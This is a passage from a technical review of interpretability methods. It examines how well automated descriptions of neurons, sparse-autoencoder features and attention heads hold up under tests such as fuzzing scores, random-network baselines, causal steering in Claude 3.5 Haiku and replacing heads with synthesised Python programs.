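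The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, a coverage of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, did not respond to "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping but responded in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1. A strong correlation was unlikely because all 300 original scores lay between 0.8 and 1. Even so, the result means that a description scoring 0.95 was no more trustworthy than one scoring 0.8.

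Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. In a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced a "years" neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found little or no such effect. This test checks for more than most descriptions claim, since a neuron can respond to years while many others carry the same information.

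*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) had already shown how much the choice of text matters. In each of three collections of text, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, suggested a clear meaning, but the three meanings were unrelated. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates. In novels, they described someone pulling out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

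The neuron was not unusual, since the neurons the researchers studied showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how they were chosen. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A shared pattern among the top examples for a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction as a unit.

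These experiments used one vector per sentence, whereas attention features have an activation at every token, so the numbers may not apply to them. But trying several kinds of text is just as useful a remedy for attention features. Friedman and colleagues used web text for training, extraction and testing, so the "If … then" rule might do worse on computer code, where the two words are used differently.

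### Features of networks that have learned nothing

If almost any direction in BERT can look meaningful, perhaps an untrained network would too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this with the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained residual-stream SAEs on five versions of each model:

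- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, as a control

Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 features per SAE. In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In smaller models, the trained version had a clearer advantage.

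The control suggests that random networks score so well because they turn the same word into similar vectors each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "bank", and a language model can correctly describe it as "the word 'bank'". In the control, "bank" has a different vector each time, so there is no stable pattern for the SAE to find.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later features respond to more abstract things. In the randomised models it tended to stay low, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The fuzzing score did not reflect this difference because a correct description scores well even if the feature is trivial.

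Equal scores for a trained model and a random one would therefore mean that a high average is no evidence that training produced the features. The descriptions could still be accurate, since "the word 'bank'" may correctly describe a feature of a random network. Heap and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that equal scores make a trained model's features no better than a random one's. A higher average for the trained model would not prove that a given description is good, because the average does not show which descriptions account for the difference.

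### Finding out which step failed

A low score can come from a feature with no clear meaning or from a poor description of a good feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) presents a tool to help people tell these apart. For each of 16,384 residual-stream features of Gemma 2 9B, the tool shows 20 activating passages and three descriptions, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each description has a fuzzing score, a detection score and a score for how similar its embedding is to those of the activating passages. The tool also highlights phrases on which the descriptions agree.

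Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours with it. They first compared pairs of similar features, then judged whether the descriptions fit, and finally looked for the cause of any mismatch. Each researcher assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier used their judgements to label the rest.

| Category | Meaning | Features, across the three researchers |
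|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions fit the activating passages | 7,319–8,403 |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no common pattern | 7,123–7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a word fragment | 70–1,187 |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a topic or tone | 243–731 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 18–57 |

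If these totals are roughly right, better prompts for the explainer would fix few of the failures, because most of them come from the features. But the totals depend heavily on the classifier. Kim and colleagues checked it against reference labels from Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors, using 233 features that at least one researcher had labelled by hand. They averaged the F1 scores for the five categories. The researchers' manual labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29.

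Categories assigned from the automatic scores alone had an agreement of 0.36 with the reference labels. A complete session by one researcher, including the classifier's labels, was only slightly better, at 0.37 to 0.41. Combining all three sessions raised agreement to 0.62, largely because every feature in the test then had a manual label. The reference labels are also judgements, so agreement with them does not establish that the categories are correct.

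The automatic scores were worst at recognising noise. They classed 58% of the noisy features as well explained and only 10% as noisy, whereas the researchers identified 67–87% as noisy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scores, because the cut-off for "well explained" was an average of 0.35, which is below the score of about 0.5 that guessing would give. A stricter cut-off would presumably have let fewer noisy features through. However, the researchers missed more of the truly well-explained features than the scores did.

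Testing each feature separately misses some failures. One feature was active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's description fit its passages, and only a side-by-side comparison revealed the arbitrary boundary between the features.

Agreement between explainers can also mislead. One researcher read the phrases the explainers shared before reading the passages, looked for the wrong thing, and later had to reverse three decisions. The two researchers who formed their own idea before reading the phrases did not have this problem.

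### Rare triggers and duplicate features

A description can also pass because the test has no examples of what the description gets wrong. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about one token in 10,000. A small random sample would probably mention neither, so a description that covers only Socrates would look perfect. Most tests reduce this risk by separately sampling passages where the feature is active, but if 95% of those passages concern Socrates, a sample of ten will still include no mention of Los Angeles about 60% of the time.

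Their own test asks a language model to rank three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range. The score is the share of questions with all three in the right order, and guessing would get one question in six right. They checked the method on 80 artificial features by comparing each correct description with one that swaps the middle and high levels. The correct description scored higher for all 80 features with ranking, for 67 with scoring of binned activation strengths, and for at most 22 with yes-or-no scoring. Yes-or-no scoring was bound to do badly because the swap does not change where the feature is active.

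Their finding that the most active features are harder to interpret comes from applying this ranking test to more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. For the quarter of features with the largest average share of total activation, the language model got 61.8% of the rankings right, compared with 64.1% for the others. The gap appeared in 65.2% of the SAEs. The difference is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs, but it is a disadvantage for anyone who mainly cares about the most active features.

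Those features also had more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if the directions they write have a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most active quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average feature.

In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a feature active on "the" and another active on possessives such as "whose" write similar directions. In a sample, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven in common. Adding either direction to the model's activations made the same target word, "aim", more likely. A description of when each feature fires could be completely accurate and still leave out that the two have much the same effect.

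### Better negatives and baselines

The most direct way to test a description is to use negatives that resemble the positives. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Claude Haiku 5.5 received 30 tokens that activate an SAE feature and 30 that do not, then wrote a rule of at most 20 words. The inactive tokens matched the active ones in length, frequency and whether they were English words, so a rule such as "short common words" could not separate the two groups. In a separate query, the model applied the rule to new tokens without the original examples in its prompt.

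With these negatives, 79% of randomly chosen features received a rule, but only 26% passed the test, which required a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Even with matching, a rule for one feature related to the letter "b" scored 0.93 on new tokens but had an F1 of 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, because samples with fixed group sizes favour broad rules. The feature also responded to tokens like "getBean" and "listBox", where the "b" comes later.

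Chen proposes a similar remedy for fuzzing, giving each inactive passage the same pattern of marks as a randomly chosen active one. Neither the position nor the number of marks would then reveal the answer. Chen proves that this removes the shortcut but does not build the test.

Shuffled descriptions address a different problem, which is that a score can be high for reasons unrelated to the description. Huang and colleagues encountered this problem when they used a small classifier to combine several neurons with similar descriptions. Combining 16 neurons raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.73, but 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69 with the same kind of classifier, so most of the score came from having many neurons to combine.

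### Which problems also affect symbolic rules

| Problem | Labels graded by a language model | Symbolic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Marks reveal the answer | Yes, in fuzzing | No |
| The scorer misreads the description | Yes | No |
| The wording is vague | Yes | Only in the names of input features |
| Negatives are too easy | Yes | Yes |
| The text is too narrow | Yes | Yes |
| Random networks may score well | Yes | Probably |
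| Features overlap or split arbitrarily | Yes | Yes |

Checking a symbolic rule needs only a lookup, so there are no marks to exploit or wording to misread. But in Friedman and colleagues' test, token position may be a cue. A skip-gram feature needs an earlier word, so its strongest activations probably come later in the 64-token sequences than the randomly chosen negatives do. Any rule's key is also more likely to have appeared by a later position. For example, a key feature that is active on 1% of tokens and unrelated to the output feature will have appeared at least once in 36% of cases after 44 tokens, but in only 27% after 31 tokens. Choosing negatives at the same positions as the positives would remove this advantage.

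A shuffled baseline would be just as easy to run on rules, by scoring each output feature with the list of pairs extracted for another feature of the same head. Long lists of common words might do fairly well on almost any feature, and this baseline would show how well.

Running the extraction on a head with random weights would be another revealing control. The formulas for attention scores and value scores hold for any head, trained or not, so the extraction might well find rules that predict a random head's features. Those rules could be accurate even if they paired words as arbitrarily as "Both" and "én". A good F1 would then show that the extraction works, but not that the head had learned anything worth describing.

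Both scores depend on the direction that an input feature writes, so two input features with nearly the same direction get nearly the same scores and may both appear in the list. Some of the 100 pairs for an output feature could therefore be near-duplicates of each other.

In later layers, input features need written labels, so the problems with language-model labels affect rules too. One could measure this effect by replacing each input feature's activation with a judgement of whether its label applies, then scoring the rule again.

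## Steering query and key features to test an explanation

A rule can score well on new text and still give the wrong cause, as the water rule for the riverbank feature does. Changing a feature inside the model tests the cause more directly. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to test explanations of single attention decisions in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

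The work started from attribution graphs, diagrams Anthropic researchers had developed to show how strongly each active feature influences later ones on a given prompt. The graphs treat the attention weights as fixed to keep these influences linear. One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". Its graph had a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. The model had clearly copied the name, but the graph did not show why its heads had attended to that word.

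### Finding the heads and what attracts them

To explain a link, Kamath and colleagues first find the heads that carry it. Suppose a source feature at position $s$ has activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature at position $t$, one layer later, has activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$. Head $h$ contributes

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} v_s\right) a^{(h)}_{t,s}$$

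to the link between them, where the last factor is the head's attention from $t$ to $s$. They call this contribution the head loading.

The formula only works for neighbouring layers. Over longer distances, information can pass through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information that crosses five attention layers can go through one head or none in each, which gives 13⁵, or about 371,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link crosses only one attention layer. However, links through the MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt.

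The second step explains the attention of the heads with high loadings. Kamath and colleagues expand the attention score into pairs of features, as Friedman and colleagues do, but they use the activations from one prompt. They also keep the terms that involve the SAE's constant vector (the bias) or the part it fails to reproduce (the error), so that all the terms add up to the score. They call these terms QK attributions and rank them by size. A meaningless pair such as "Both" and "én" can top the list only if both features are active at the two positions.

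### "Aunt Sally"

Haiku copies the name in two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt", mostly because a "first name" feature on the query side matches a "title preceding name" feature on the key side. These heads add to "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Together, the steps follow the rule "after 'Aunt', predict a name that appeared earlier as the name of an aunt or uncle".

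To test the second step, the researchers changed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their attention scores. The heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it, but the copying stopped and Haiku predicted generic names for aunts. This confirms that the features were necessary for the heads to attend to "Sally", and that this attention was necessary for the answer. A useful further test would have been to add the features to another name in the text and see whether Haiku copied that name instead.

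The paper describes the change both as removing the features and as steering them negatively. Negative steering is a harsher test than removal because it can give the heads an input they never normally receive.

Kamath and colleagues had to steer many heads, roughly 3–10% of the total. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start to do so. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they had to steer fewer than half as many. Steering a single head might therefore have no visible effect on the answer even if the explanation of that head is right.

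The rule is also incomplete, because several pairs of features raise the same score. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the last position matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature at "Sue", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle also match each other. These two matches are independent; for example, the "Mary" feature does not interact strongly with the aunt-or-uncle feature. The query-side bias also pairs with name features, so these heads tend to attend to names even without these matches. The researchers call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. They also left out position, which presumably matters when a text mentions two aunts.

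They found parallel mechanisms again when Haiku had to give the opposite of "petit" (small) in French. Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made Haiku predict words like "peu" and "faible" instead of "grand". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examines an "opposite of" prompt in a different model and reports agreement with these results. But in that model, the "opposite" features influence the keys, and the queries depend mostly on features for bracketed tokens, so the agreement seems fairly loose.

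### Choosing the correct option

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The original graph showed only that the letter came from the "B" token.

According to the QK attributions, the heads that fetch the letter respond to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. The query-side bias makes them attend to correct answers in any context, and they do so more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The rule is "when a multiple-choice answer is due, attend to the option marked as correct and copy its letter".

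Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B and added it to those of A or C, which changed Haiku's answer. This is stronger evidence than the "Aunt Sally" test because they also added the feature where it was absent. The experiment does not show which token matters, since they steered all the tokens from the content of one option to the start of the next option's content.

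The rule also doesn't explain the hardest part, which is how the model identifies 1945 as the correct answer. The graph suggests that a feature for 1945 as the end of the war combines with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. The researchers could not trace this further because the SAE's error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the same query and key features operating on 129 two-option questions, and another pair that can lower attention to the correct option. However, the rule can't cover every multiple-choice question. The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that when the options come before the question, a model can't yet compute which option is correct as it processes them. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still answered 91.8% of a set of easy questions correctly in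 this order, compared with 98.6% in the usual order. The heads with the largest direct effect on the answer were nearly the same for both orders.

The post infers that these models mainly use some other mechanism, but the same heads could also respond to different features in the two cases. Luger and colleagues found this kind of flexibility when they returned to one of Haiku's answer-selecting heads, which also helps with sentiment classification and two-speaker dialogue in ordinary text. Each task activates a separate set of features, but the head's key weights map features that mean roughly "this is the relevant content" to similar directions. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general job, but they haven't yet described it precisely enough to test the description on every example.

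### Yellow bananas and red bananas

When asked to answer yes or no, Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall that bananas are yellow and compare this with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of such a step.

Two sets of heads, called concordance heads and discordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana". A yellow feature on the query side and a banana feature on the key side together raise the attention scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads. A red feature on the query side has the opposite effects. The concordance heads activate a "plausible properties of things" feature at the colour, and the discordance heads activate a "discordant statements" feature.

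The rule for the concordance heads would be "fires on a property if an earlier noun has that property". Skip-gram rules could express this only one case at a time, as "[banana] … [yellow]", "[grass] … [green]" and so on. The two answers differ because which heads attend to "banana" depends on whether the colour matches the noun. The features that the heads copy from "banana" are partly generic noun features and do not explain the difference.

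The researchers left "yellow" in the text but weakened one yellow feature and strengthened one red feature in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate steering strength. This confirms that the colour features determine which heads attend, and that changing them is enough to change the answer.

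Amplifying the output of one concordance or discordance head was also enough to flip the answer. This shows what an amplified head can do, which may be more than it does in ordinary use. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues speculate that a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, while a single clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

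The same heads seem to check sums. In "18+5=23?", a feature at "23" represents numbers separated by intervals of five. It matches the "5", and this match raises the score of the concordance heads. If the sum is 18 + 6, the "6" lowers the score. Again, the researchers found no clear evidence that the model first computes the answer. They did not determine how many kinds of property the heads can check, so "has that property" in the rule is broader than the evidence supports.

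### One prompt or every prompt

The rules that Friedman and colleagues extracted make a prediction for every text, so one can measure their precision and coverage, but nobody has tested whether the input features in the rules cause the activity. The Haiku explanations passed a causal test, but on a prompt the researchers had chosen, so there are no precision or coverage figures for them.

An explanation can be correct for every prompt someone examines and still lead them to the wrong rule. Luger and colleagues also ran QK attributions on the Haiku head that links the two tokens of a year only for years up to 1986. On single examples, the attributions matched a key-side feature for "1" with a query-side feature for the three remaining digits, but they did not show the 1986 limit.

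Checking more prompts of different kinds would help, but much of the work would be manual. QK attributions also leave out the competition between positions. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter. Luger and colleagues note that their tool would miss a simple head that attends to A when A is present and to B otherwise, because looking at B alone would not reveal that A has priority. Distractors raise the same problem.

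### Scoring a word against its competitors

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) include competing tokens in the score. They look for the smallest set of signals whose removal would have stopped a head from attending to a given token. A signal is what an earlier component, such as a head or an MLP, has written into a few directions that the head reads.

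Franco and Crovella replace softmax with a quantity they call relative attention, which is the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and there are $d$ tokens to choose from, the relative attention of token $i$ is

$$c_i = s_i - \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s_j$$

Any token with more than an equal share of the attention has a positive $c_i$. Because the formula is linear, $c_i$ can be split exactly into contributions from the independent components of the head's QK matrix, and then into contributions from earlier parts of the model. The method keeps the smallest sets of contributions that add up to the total. It takes one run of the model and needs no SAE. A few directions were usually enough. Changing the signals found this way affected the model's performance, and some of these signals control attention sinks.

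However, an average is a poor substitute for softmax. In the rowing sentence, suppose "river" has a score of 3, the opening token 2, "bank" 0 and the other nine words −5 each.

| Scores | Relative attention of "river" | Actual attention to "river" |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.9 | 0.70 |
| The nine other words at −10 | 11.0 | 0.71 |
| "Savings", with a score of 4, replaces one of the nine | 6.1 | 0.24 |

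Lowering the scores of words that already receive little attention from the head greatly changes relative attention but barely affects actual attention. A word that competes strongly for attention has a large effect on actual attention and almost none on relative attention.

The successor method, ACC++, works with the actual attention weight. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, define each candidate signal as what one component writes in one direction. If signal $m$ adds $C_{mj}$ to the score of token $j$, its importance for the attention to token $i$ is

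$$\int_0^1 p_i(z)\Big(C_{mi} - \sum_j p_j(z)\, C_{mj}\Big)\,dz$$

where $p_j(z)$ is the attention to token $j$ after multiplying all the scores by $z$. The bracket compares what the signal adds to the chosen token with what it adds on average, weighted by attention. A signal that raises every score equally therefore counts for nothing.

The gradient Friedman and colleagues use to rank pairs makes a similar comparison, but it becomes tiny once a token has nearly all the attention. The integral reduces this problem because it starts from equal attention to every token and moves gradually to the actual weights.

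ACC++ then removes signals in order of importance until the attention falls below a threshold. The threshold is between 1.5 and 2.5 times an equal share of attention, so in a text of 12 tokens it could be 0.21. For signals on the key side, the method removes what the component wrote in that direction at every position, because attention is divided among all positions.

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on several tasks, including one in which a model must complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. On that task, the average number of connections in the traced circuit fell from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma 2 2B, and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small. Removing the signals in this task often changed the model's performance, while removing random ones had much less effect. The vectors in the residual stream hardly changed direction (cosine similarity close to 0.99), so the effect probably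 doesn't come from pushing the model into an unnatural state.

A language model then described the signals, using the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if its description fit the signal's strongest contexts significantly more often than random ones. By this lenient criterion, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

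The circuits also show how much an explanation can depend on the prompt. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 attends to the name that should come next. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 9.9 uses this mark. When the right name comes first in the pair, that mark would point to the wrong name, so the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Kissane and colleagues had also found that GPT-2 small tracks which name comes before "and". Someone who studied only one name order would explain those prompts correctly but infer the wrong rule for the head.

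ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. It also starts from a token that received a lot of attention, so explaining an absence rule would require tracing the attention to the distractor and then checking what the feature loses.

### Moving attention by editing keys

The covariance method looks for a property that a head uses across many prompts. For queries $q$ and keys $k$ that do or do not match in a chosen property, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* computes

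$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

The main components of $\Delta C$ give a few directions in the head's query space and matching ones in its key space. The test is to swap the parts of two tokens' keys that lie along the key directions. If the head uses the property, its attention should move from one token to the other.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read a list of items followed by a category, such as fruits. Three of its heads attend to the items in that category, and one direction was enough to represent each of five categories. On 1,000 test prompts, swapping the keys of, say, a fruit and an animal within the space of these five directions moved attention from the fruit to the animal far more than swapping them within five random dimensions did. But some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads must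 also use information outside this space.

In another experiment, the prompts described nine objects in nine boxes, and the task was to name the box that held one of them. The heads used the order in which the objects appeared, which took two or three dimensions, and the identity of the object, which took nine or ten. Swapping either property moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The test for order involved objects that had not been used to find the directions, so its result does not depend on particular words.

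These tests cover many more texts than the Haiku cases, although all the prompts in an experiment follow one template. They measure where the head attends, not what the model answers, so they support only the QK half of a rule. The method can also fail to separate properties. In small trained heads with too few dimensions for two properties, the properties shared directions, and the method could not recover how many dimensions each had.

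Someone has to choose the property first, so the method may be most useful for checking a rule that came from another method. For the concordance heads, one could compare colours that fit an earlier noun with colours that do not, then swap the relevant parts of the keys for "banana" and "strawberry". If the rule is right, attention from "yellow" should move to "strawberry".

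## Replacing attention heads with programs

Steering tests one part of an explanation by changing one part of a computation. A stricter test replaces the whole component with its description, so that any error in the description can affect the model's predictions. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (June 2026), Hayes, Li and Andreas described attention heads in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3B and BERT as Python functions, then ran those functions in place of the heads' own attention.

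### From attention maps to Python

*ViewLLM*, an earlier project page by the same three researchers, Hayes, Andreas and Li, gives three examples of such functions, each a program of about ten lines. One makes every token attend to the next token, another spreads attention evenly over all later punctuation marks, and a third links words that a grammar parser connects. All three can attend to later tokens, which BERT's heads can do but GPT-2's cannot.

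The 2026 pipeline writes a program for every head automatically:

1. It runs the model on TinyStories, a collection of short and simple stories, and records each head's attention weights.
2. It keeps the top 2.5% of the weights and lists them in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, as pairs of words with a number for each pair.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the prompt and writes a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a full table of attention weights. The function can call standard tools for parsing grammar.
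4. The pipeline checks that the function runs and compares its output with the real attention. Claude then sees the sentences where the function did best and worst, and revises it once.
5. The pipeline keeps whichever of the two versions does better on held-out stories.

This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models, from fewer than 4,000 candidates. The language model cost about $150.

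For the invented riverbank head, a good program might be:

```python
def riverbank(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    for t in range(n):
        water = [i for i in range(t)
                 if tokens[i] in ("river", "stream", "canal")]
        if tokens[t] == "bank" and water:
            A[t, water] = 1 / len(water)
        else:
            A[t, 0] = 1
    return A
```

At "bank", the program divides the attention equally among any earlier words for a waterway. Everywhere else, it puts all the attention on the first token.

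### The overlap score

To measure how well a program fits, Hayes, Li and Andreas compare its table $\hat A$ with the real one, $A$, using intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

Suppose the program above runs on the text "The river bank". Each list gives the weights on "The", "river" and "bank", in that order.

| Query | Real attention | Program | Sum of minima | Sum of maxima |
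|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| river | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| bank | 0.25, 0.70, 0.05 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Total | | | 2.60 | 3.40 |

The overlap is 2.60 / 3.40, or 0.76. Each row of both tables adds up to one, so the score depends only on the average share $s$ of attention that the program puts in the right place, here 0.87:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{s}{2 - s}$$

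An overlap of 0.69 therefore means that about 82% of the attention is in the right place.

The score gives every position the same weight, which is a problem for heads that are idle most of the time. In the 12-word rowing sentence, suppose the riverbank head puts all its attention on the first token at the first 11 positions. At "bank", it gives 0.71 to "river", 0.26 to the first token and 0.03 to "bank". The program above gets an overlap of 0.95. A program that always attends to the first token gets 0.88, although it misses the head's only interesting behavior, attending from "bank" to "river".

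### Most heads borrow another head's program

After writing the programs, the researchers tried every program in a model's library on every head and recorded the best match. They call the program written for a head its "intended" program.

| Model | Heads | Mean overlap, intended program | Mean overlap, best program (appendix) | Mean overlap, best program (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
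| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | not measured | not measured | 0.79 |

The results for the best programs differ by seven or eight points between the main text and the appendix. In both, these programs clearly beat uniform attention and two random baselines. BERT had the poorest fit of the four models, perhaps because its tokens can attend in both directions.

The best program for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, was one that Claude had written for a different head. Only six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama were best fitted by their own program. A program written for one head can still describe another correctly, but Claude usually failed to find the best available description from a head's own examples. A program that fits dozens of heads also doesn't show how they differ, just as the first-token program doesn't distinguish the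 riverbank head from any other idle head.

Hayes, Li and Andreas suggest that overlap rises with model size because heads in larger models have narrower jobs. But overlap for the intended programs falls from 0.46 in GPT-2 to 0.28 in TinyLlama. Part of the rise in the other columns may come from the number of candidate programs, which was 704 for each TinyLlama head and only 144 for each GPT-2 head. The appendix also describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate, with fewer high-confidence matches than in GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with Llama-3B having the highest mean.

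In GPT-2, heads in earlier layers were generally harder to fit with programs than heads in later ones. Skip-gram rules show the opposite trend, but they predict output features, which also depend on what a head copies. First-token heads do not obviously explain why later heads were easier to fit, because the paper reports that first-token programs are most common in early layers.

### Running the programs inside the model

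Hayes, Li and Andreas then replaced heads' attention weights with their best programs' output while the model ran, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, an increase in loss of about 0.15. Across pairs of heads and programs, higher overlap went with a smaller rise in perplexity, with a rank correlation stronger than −0.9 in every model.

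This test used the same kind of simple stories that Claude had seen when writing the programs. For a broader test, the researchers used six multiple-choice benchmarks on science and common sense. Accuracy held up until they had replaced 30–40% of the heads. With only 200 questions per benchmark, the standard error on each is about 3.5 percentage points, so a small loss could go unnoticed.

The 25% figure is for the heads that are easiest to fit. A substantial share of heads have an overlap below 0.60, and the researchers attribute the loss of accuracy when more heads are replaced mostly to these heads.

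The test is more convincing because the models had no chance to adapt to the programs. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) installed programs in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and then retrained it. The model recovered its behaviour almost perfectly, but it had learned to bypass the programs. When Somani changed the training so that the programs had to matter, the model did the work in a later head instead. In a GPT-2-sized model, he therefore froze all weights except those the installed program uses to read and write. The resulting circuit chose the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 test prompts, but it is part of a model he had modified for the purpose.

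### Wrong programs and deleted heads

A replacement test needs a control, because a model may tolerate almost any change to certain heads. In one control, Hayes, Li and Andreas sorted the programs into six categories and gave each replaced head a random program from a category other than that of its best match. With 25% of the heads replaced, accuracy was mostly close to guessing:

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-2 small | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3B |
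|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.25 | 0.268 | 0.287 | 0.277 |
| PIQA | 0.50 | 0.563 | 0.480 | 0.483 |
| SciQ | 0.25 | 0.385 | 0.255 | 0.323 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.25 | 0.310 | 0.255 | 0.257 |
| Social IQA | 0.33 | 0.370 | 0.362 | 0.368 |
| COPA | 0.50 | 0.527 | 0.553 | 0.523 |

The categories were not cleanly separate and failed the researchers' own check for separation in all three models. Some "wrong" programs may therefore have resembled the right ones, which should have made the control less damaging.

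Replacing a head with the wrong program can be far worse than deleting it. The riverbank head normally attends to the first token, whose value adds almost nothing. If a wrong program makes it attend to the previous word instead, the head copies something irrelevant at every position, whereas deleting the head only loses the signal at "bank".

Deletion would therefore be a more demanding control, and the programs might look much less impressive when compared with it. Programs that attend mainly to the first token fit a substantial share of GPT-2's heads well, and deleting such a head may do little more harm than replacing it. The researchers acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are not very complex, and that the slight gains in accuracy at low replacement levels may resemble the effect of pruning. Yet they conclude that their method can almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40%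 of heads. The accuracy results don't support this conclusion if the model doesn't need those heads.

Newer models can apparently do without many of the heads that attend mainly to the first token. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) deleted the most extreme of these heads without replacing them. At a pruning ratio of 25%, Gemma 3 12B's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 0.716 to 0.694, while its perplexity rose from 10.2 to 13.6. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 0.673 to 0.631 and perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Multiple-choice accuracy is evidently less sensitive than perplexity to the loss of these heads, so the perplexity results are better evidence for the programs. However, the two studies used different models and texts, so their figures are not directly comparable.

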